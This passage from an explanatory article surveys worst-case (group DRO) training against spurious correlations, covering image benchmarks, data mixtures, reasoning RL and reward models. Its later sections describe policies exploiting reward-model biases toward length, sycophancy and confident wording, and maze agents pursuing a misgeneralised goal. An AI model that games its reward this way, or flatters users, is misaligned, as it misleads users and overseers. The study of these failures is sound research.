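|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% |
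| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average, worst group | 22.3% | 48.4% | 35.8% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% |
| Average, all four groups | 64.7% | 71.3% | 68.8% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% |

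CFKD did best overall, but it also had the most help, from a teacher network that was trained on unbiased data and could classify the rare examples correctly. This network stood in for a human expert. Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. For example, the rare group in the CelebA Blond test set has 165 pictures, so group DRO's gain on the symmetric version, from 38.2% to 39.4%, amounts to two pictures.

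The design put group DRO at a disadvantage because the method normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that already classified almost all its training images correctly. The training losses were close to zero, so the gradients were small, and group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data. On symmetric Squares, it corrected about half of the rare cases, but the network's decision boundary became irregular and it lost some accuracy on the common groups.

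Last-layer retraining was at a similar disadvantage. It usually uses held-out data, but Delzer and Bender gave it 32 of the original training images (372 for Follicles). In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly. The study is good evidence about repairing biased networks with very little data, but weaker evidence about how well either method works when used as its inventors intended.

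### True and inferred group labels

Group labels might not exist in practice, so Delzer and Bender also inferred them with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a heatmap of what influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to draw most of the clusters by hand, and still obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The table shows average group accuracy over those five.

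| Method | True labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Group DRO seems to have lost little on average from using inferred labels, but the effect varied widely. On asymmetric Camelyon17, inferred labels reduced its worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below that of the uncorrected network. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, they raised it from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though only 20% of the pictures assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. The wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mostly to selecting models on two validation images per rare group.

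With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A biased model that is right on 30% of a rare group has a 9% chance of classifying both images correctly. A search over 50 such models with independent mistakes would almost certainly find one that gets both right. A good model with 80% accuracy on the group has a 36% chance of misclassifying at least one.

On asymmetric CelebA Blond, for example, P-ClArC scored best in validation when applied after the first layer, but its test accuracy was highest when it was applied after the sixth. On Follicles, a different way of computing the shortcut's direction would have raised P-ClArC's average group accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%, but this option was not selected in validation. Group DRO's results were more consistent than RR-ClArC's, probably because it had fewer settings to tune and so fewer chances to select a model that scored well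 in validation by luck.

### Shifts that nobody planted

In most of these experiments the researchers chose or created the shortcut, so they knew which groups to form. Worst-case training does less well on benchmarks of natural shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, which combines seven image datasets, including Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, with nine training methods. They trained 45,900 networks, each time leaving one environment out for testing. Carefully tuned ERM matched the state of the art, and on four datasets it beat the best published average by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

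Group DRO was one of the nine methods, but its groups were whole environments rather than combinations of label and shortcut. In the bird example, grouping by background alone did not push the model to drop the background rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that, except in the coloured digits, how images relate to labels probably depends little on the environment. There may therefore have been few shortcuts that such groups could expose.

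*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark built from distribution shifts that occur in real applications. Delzer and Bender list it with DomainBed and *Change is Hard* among the independent comparisons whose results are often mixed, with ERM sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods.

Yang and colleagues explain part of this pattern by separating four kinds of shift. They describe an input by its core features $x_c$, which identify the label, and an attribute $a$, such as the background:

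$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_c \mid y)}{P(x_c)} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_c)}{P(a \mid x_c)} \cdot P(y)$$

For a picture with a waterbird's shape, the first and last factors multiply to 0.90. The middle factor is 1.10 if the background is water and 0.36 if it is land, so the probability of "waterbird" is 99% on water and 32% on land. Spurious correlations and attribute imbalance (where some attribute values are rare in training) both act through this middle factor. Class imbalance acts through $P(y)$. In attribute generalisation, the test data contain attribute values that never occurred in training.

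The 20 methods improved robustness to some of these shifts but not to others. Only four of the 12 datasets have a spurious correlation by this classification. Group DRO had its clearest advantage over balancing on MultiNLI, which is not one of the four because its main problem is attribute imbalance. Park and colleagues reproduce the benchmark's results for three of the four.

| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
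|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1% | 69.1% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 95.1% | 62.6% | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 91.3% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 85.6% |

The gain is smallest on MetaShift, where the rarest group makes up 8.6% of the training data, compared with about 1% in the other two datasets.

More recent results are also mixed. Tan and colleagues compared 19 methods, including group DRO, on texts whose source correlates with the label. They found that ERM failed when the correlation changed, and that removing the correlation from the training data remained a strong baseline.

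Hossain and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO on four satellite datasets with three pretrained models, training only the final part of each model. Group DRO had the higher worst-group score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but in eight of those the gain was about a point or less. The two largest gains, of 15 and 8 points, were on the dataset whose smallest group has 25 test images. Group DRO sometimes lowered the overall score, in one case from 47.7 to 43.0.

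The strongest positive result is on tabular data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* compared ERM with group DRO on inferred groups, training the same few parameters in both cases. Average worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks was 47.3% with ERM and 72.6% with group DRO, so the gain comes from the objective and not the extra training. However, on census income data from three US states, the results depended on where the training data came from.

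| Training state | Test state | Pretrained model, worst group | With group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% |
| Arizona | Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Michigan | Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Michigan | Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Massachusetts | Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% |

Group DRO helped when the training data came from Arizona or Michigan, where the pretrained model did badly on some group. It hurt when the data came from Massachusetts, where the pretrained model was already above 70%.

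### Why gains may not carry over

In natural data, the groups that matter may be unknown. When Delzer and Bender looked for gender groups in CelebA Blond, their clusters often followed background colour instead. In Camelyon17, the clusters followed a black bar that covered part of some images and happened to occur in only one class. Either feature could be a further shortcut, but without labels for it the researchers could not measure accuracy on the images that broke the pattern. Some groups have no training examples, as in one of the 12 datasets in *Change is Hard*, so group DRO cannot give them weight.

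The relation between inputs and labels may also change. After a shift, the expected loss is

$$\sum_g q'_g \, R'_g(\theta)$$

where $q'_g$ are the new group proportions and $R'_g$ the new losses within the groups. Group DRO guards against any change in the proportions but assumes that the losses within groups stay the same. Between two states, people with the same job and education may have different chances of a high income. No reweighting of records from the first state contains that information about the second.

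Different kinds of shift often occur together. Half of the 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues classified combine at least two. Suppose a new site for bird photographs has blurrier cameras, which raise the shape rule's error from 10% to 30%, and 20% of its birds are on the unexpected background. The background rule's error rises from 5% in training to 20%, which is still lower than the shape rule's 30%. A model that ignores the background would therefore do worse at this site than one that still uses the shortcut.

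## Using worst-case training in language models and reward models

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Later stages of training teach it to solve problems or to give responses that people prefer. Researchers have tried worst-case training at each of these stages, and with agents that act in simulated environments. They rarely define groups by combining a label with a shortcut, so the worst-case group is often one that is difficult for the model rather than one where a shortcut fails.

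| Use | Groups | What makes a group the worst | Can it expose a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Topics or sources of text | The model has the most left to learn there | Only if the shortcut fails in some source |
| Reasoning | Problems of similar difficulty, or parts of a response | High loss | Only by accident |
| Reward models | Groups of annotators | The model fits their preferences badly | Only if the groups disagree about it |
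| Agents | Environments | The agent falls furthest short of the best possible result | Yes, if some environment separates the intended goal from the learned one |

### From topics to data mixtures

Pretraining text comes from many sources, and ordinary training gives little weight to the rare ones. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues measured the effect in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 32 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. On Yelp reviews, a model trained only on such reviews had a perplexity of 32, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43.

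Their remedy, topic CVaR, sorts sentences into topics automatically and limits how far the adversary can raise each topic's share. CVaR over single sentences would have favoured ungrammatical ones. The ordinary loss was also unsuitable, because some topics are harder to predict than others. Suppose the best possible loss is 5.0 on news and 3.0 on reviews, and a model has losses of 5.1 and 4.0. News has the higher loss, although the model can barely improve on it. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the best loss for each topic, which is the regret baseline from the discussion of unequal noise. Reviews then become the worst case, because their gap is 1.0 and the gap for news is only 0.1. With this baseline, topic CVaR gave a perplexity on reviews 5.5 points lower than ordinary training on the same mixture.

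DoReMi, a method from Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, uses the same idea to choose the proportions of the training data:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the sources, using its excess loss over the reference model.
3. Average the group weights over all the training steps.
4. Train a large model in the ordinary way on data mixed in these proportions.

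For source $i$ with $n_i$ tokens in the batch, the excess loss is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j} \max\{\ell_{\text{proxy},j} - \ell_{\text{ref},j},\; 0\}$$

where $j$ runs over those tokens. The weight of each source grows in proportion to $e^{\eta\lambda_i}$, as in the standard algorithm. A source gains weight if the reference model predicts it well and the proxy does not yet.

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. They used two models with 280 million parameters to choose the proportions of each source for training a model with 8 billion parameters. This took 8% of the compute needed to train the larger model. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage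 points higher than with the default mixture, and its perplexity was lower on all 22 sources. Accuracy was lower when the proportions were based only on the proxy's loss, which favours the hardest sources.

A robust proxy model with a billion parameters did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on every source, but the weights it gave the sources still produced a better mixture. DoReMi's benefit therefore comes from the data proportions, and the final model minimises an average loss.

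None of this specifically targets spurious correlations. The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy does than another model trained on the same sources, and that model may rely on the same spurious correlations. Changing the proportions of the sources also doesn't remove a correlation that holds in all of them.

Later comparisons cast doubt on DoReMi's advantage even for its intended purpose. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models on six combinations of text sources and found that no existing method they tested, including DoReMi, consistently achieved a lower average perplexity than weighting all sources equally. In their analysis, DoReMi's update implicitly assumes that training on one source improves predictions only for that source. But Xie and colleagues suspect that transfer between sources lowered the perplexity on all 22 sources.

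*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of choosing the proportions of data sources in a training mixture, including three versions of DoReMi. A simple rule called UniMax came first, both when data were plentiful and when they were scarce. It spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources but limits how often the model sees the same text. For example, with 100 billion training tokens and a limit of one pass, a 5-billion-token collection of books can make up at most 5% of the mixture.

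*DataFlex* (2026) reports a more favourable result: DoReMi raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on the MMLU knowledge test by 0.45 points over the natural proportions. However, the resulting score of 25.62% was close to the 25% expected from guessing on this four-option test. Better evidence for DoReMi is that it had the lowest overall perplexity of the three mixtures compared.

The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, use a method that measures the effect of each mixture directly and has no worst case in its objective. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) train many small models on different fixed mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and select the mixture with the best predicted average over a set of tasks. For 24 topics, their rule calls for 75 small models, each with only 30 million parameters, about a tenth of the size of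 DoReMi's two small models.

### Reweighting problems by difficulty

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful responses more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples $n$ responses to each problem and compares their rewards:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

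The advantage $A_j$ determines how strongly training encourages response $j$. If one of four responses is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal.

GRPO normally samples all problems equally often and gives each the same number of attempts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts both according to difficulty. The method groups problems by pass@8, which is how often at least one of eight responses to a problem is right, and moves them between groups as the model improves.

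Their two methods work separately. Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, because using the total would favour large groups even if they were easy. Rollout-GDRO keeps the average number of attempts fixed but moves attempts to the groups with the noisiest gradients. By their analysis, the best number of attempts grows with the square root of the gradient variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many.

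Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,100 problems. The table gives the relative improvement in pass@8 over GRPO.

| Model size | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.74% | 10.64% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.13% | 10.59% |
| 8 billion parameters | 8.96% | 9.20% |

A relative gain of 10% would raise a pass@8 of 50% to 55%. The methods shifted weight and attempts towards problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and this limit changed during training.

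These gains do not show that the models stopped using a shortcut. Suppose a model answers word problems by adding up all the numbers in them. Problems it solves this way join the easy groups, which lose weight, while those it gets wrong join the difficult groups, along with problems that need longer reasoning. The extra weight on difficult groups might discourage the shortcut, much as the error set does in Just Train Twice, but pass@8 could also rise because the model got better at long problems. A direct test would add an irrelevant number to each problem and check whether the answers changed.

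*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the worst case within each response. The method builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which gives a reward for every token. It cuts a response into at most eight spans, preferably at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, since these often mark a new step in the reasoning. The adversary then reweights the spans within a KL or chi-squared ball.

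On five mathematics benchmarks, the robust versions improved on RTO by up to 5.5 percentage points and never did worse. The coding results, for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, are less clear.

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 87.8% | 60.6% | 37.8% |
| Robust version, chi-squared ball | 88.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Robust version, KL ball | 85.4% | 70.2% | 40.5% |
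| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 84.8% | 69.4% | 40.5% |

Both robust versions beat RTO on the last two benchmarks, but supervised fine-tuning did about as well. Here, too, a high-loss span may contain a difficult step, an unusual phrase or a failed shortcut, and the method treats them all the same way. One of the mathematics benchmarks consists of school problems translated into Spanish, so it tests how well the model handles another language and doesn't show whether the model relied on a particular shortcut.

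### How length becomes a shortcut

Many tasks have no checkable answer, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the usual model, the probability that an annotator prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

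Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes.

Annotators' choices correlate with features that do not make a response better, such as length and agreement with the user's stated opinion (sycophancy). *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer response won 56% to 63% of the comparisons in public datasets. Reward models trained on these data amplified this mild preference into a strong correlation between length and score.

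Training a policy would amplify the annotators' preference for longer responses even if the reward model reproduced it exactly. Suppose two responses are equally good and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. Their scores then differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the longer response grow by a factor of $e^{\log(1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that started with equal probabilities for the two would end up choosing the longer one 98% of the time.

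RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, measures this kind of shortcut by varying the length and formatting of right and wrong responses. The right response has the richer style in easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in normal comparisons, and the plainer style in hard comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model and estimated how changing the weight of each training pair would affect the model's loss on these three sets. They then retrained it with weights chosen to lower the loss on the hard set and raise it on the easy one.

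| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The original model did worse than guessing on the hard set. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the easy and hard sets from 45 points to 17 with almost no change in overall accuracy, so the model evidently relied less on style. The weights are fixed and come from the benchmark's own losses, so this is importance weighting rather than DRO. But it shows that reweighting can reduce a reward model's reliance on a shortcut if the groups separate the shortcut from the quality of the response.

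### Robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. Jin and colleagues describe a group-robust version from 2024, which needs group labels and minimises the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta; D_g)$$

If the groups are populations of annotators, $D_g$ contains the comparisons made by population $g$. The aim is then to protect a minority whose preferences differ from the majority's, rather than to remove a shortcut.

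In the example with two equally good responses, if two groups of annotators each choose the longer one 60% of the time, every mixture of the groups does too, so worst-case training doesn't change the policy's preference. If one group chooses the longer response 70% of the time and the other 55%, the worst case is always the second group, because its choices are harder to predict. The score difference is 0.51 under ordinary training with equal numbers of comparisons from each group, and 0.20 under worst-case training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy still chooses the longer response 88% of the time. The preference disappears only if the groups lean in opposite directions or one of them has no preference.

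Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, find a similar limit with a different method. They prove that, under some technical conditions, data from several annotators is enough to recover the features that should determine the reward. The proof also requires that every annotator uses all of these features and that no spurious feature influences every annotator. The second requirement is needed because a bias shared by all annotators looks the same in the data as a legitimate reason for their choices.

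Grouping the comparisons by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter would target length directly. With equal weight on both groups, length no longer predicts which response is preferred. But some responses are longer because they contain more useful information, so balancing could create a new spurious link, as in the product-review task of Schrouff and colleagues.

Other methods use a divergence instead of groups. Jin and colleagues describe two of them. DrDPO reweights comparisons to guard against noisy data, and chi-squared preference optimisation uses a chi-squared penalty to keep the policy from exploiting errors in its estimated rewards. Neither is aimed specifically at shortcuts. Using a divergence ball around the comparison data also has the problem described earlier for photographs, since a comparison may have a high loss either because it is an exception to the shortcut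 or because the annotator was careless.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

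This can happen even if the reward model's bonus for confident wording stays the same. Suppose it adds 2 points for length and 1 point for confident wording, and the policy can give either a long, cautious answer or a short, confident one. The long answer scores 2 and the short one scores 1. Once the bonus for length is removed, the scores become 0 and 1, and the policy switches to the confident answer. Image models show a similar pattern when group DRO removes one shortcut but leaves another.

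The usual evaluation would miss the problem because it tests a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, while the trained policy produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or lowers the true quality of the responses, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. None of the 30 published studies of such corrections that they examined reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the trained policy's responses. A reward model trained with group DRO on groups defined by length would need the same test.

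A method that covers every spurious feature at once would avoid the problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second objective removes from the non-causal part any information that could predict the annotators' choices. Yang and colleagues report that the reward model is less sensitive to length and sycophancy. However, length predicts those choices in the training data, so these two objectives alone would not keep it out of the causal part.

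### Training on ties

Tie training adds comparisons in which only the spurious feature differs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that adding more ordinary comparisons would not have the same effect. DPO can learn to favour length because preferred responses are longer on average, or because length correlates with features that do matter. Both patterns come from the data distribution, so a larger sample from it contains them too.

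A tie consists of two equally good responses, for example one answer in a shorter and a longer wording. Each counts as the winner half the time. If $m$ is the difference between their scores, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

This is smallest at $m = 0$, where length makes no difference to the score. In the earlier example, adding one tie for every comparison reduces the longer response's share of wins from 60% to 55%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then chooses the longer response 88% of the time instead of 98%. With nine ties for every comparison, the policy would choose it 60% of the time.

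Training on many ties takes more compute, so Moya and colleagues study which ones to keep. The gradient of the tie loss is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie has no effect if the model gives both responses the same score. Selecting the ties with the largest score differences, or those with the largest estimated effect on the model's reliance on spurious features, required fewer ties than random selection to reduce that reliance by a similar amount.

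Tie training, like group DRO with suitable groups, requires someone to identify the shortcut. It also requires a way to change the shortcut without changing the quality of the response. But tie training creates the comparisons it needs, whereas group DRO can only reweight comparisons that annotators have already made, and these may include few pairs that differ only in length.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

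An agent can also learn a shortcut about its goal. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner of the maze during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner. If the cheese is then placed elsewhere, the mouse still finds its way through the maze but goes to the corner instead of the cheese. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

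*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats each maze as a separate environment. It uses rewards instead of losses, so the regret of a policy (a rule for acting) in a maze is the best possible expected reward there minus the policy's expected reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training mazes. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and training usually stops slightly short of the best possible average, say by $\varepsilon$. If the cheese is outside the corner in a share $\alpha$ of the mazes, always going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most $\alpha$. When $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, this policy is therefore close enough to the best average for training to stop there. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1%, a mouse that always goes to the corner can still collect 99% of the reward.

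Minimax regret rules this policy out, because its regret is close to 1 in any maze where it misses cheese that it could easily have reached. The proof assumes that the policy can see which environment it is in. Some policy then acts optimally in every environment and has zero regret, so any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each one. This makes regret a better objective here than in the earlier regression example, where no single predictor could match the best one in every environment. Maximising the lowest reward would not work as well, since a maze with unreachable cheese gives every policy a reward of zero and would always be the worst case. Every policy also has zero regret in that maze, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose it.

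The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and in the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Ordinary training sampled mazes from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods replayed mazes with high estimated regret. ACCEL, a more advanced regret-based method, also edited those mazes to create similar ones.

Ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless the goals conflicted in about 10% of the mazes, or about 1% in the version with the dish. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour at 1%. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks even when the goals conflicted in only one maze in 100,000, as long as it had the exact value of the best possible reward. If the goals didn't conflict in any training maze, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create a maze where they did.

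In practice nobody knows the best possible reward, so the methods estimate it from the highest reward the agent has achieved in that maze. This estimate failed in the task with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. A mouse that collects too many keys rarely gets a high reward by chance in a maze with few chests, so the estimated regret stays low in the mazes where the agent pursues the wrong goal.

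Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the mazes where the goals conflict. This is easy to arrange when the goal is cheese in a simulation. A reward model that favours long or flattering responses would violate this assumption, and minimising regret under its scores would train the agent to produce such responses in every environment.
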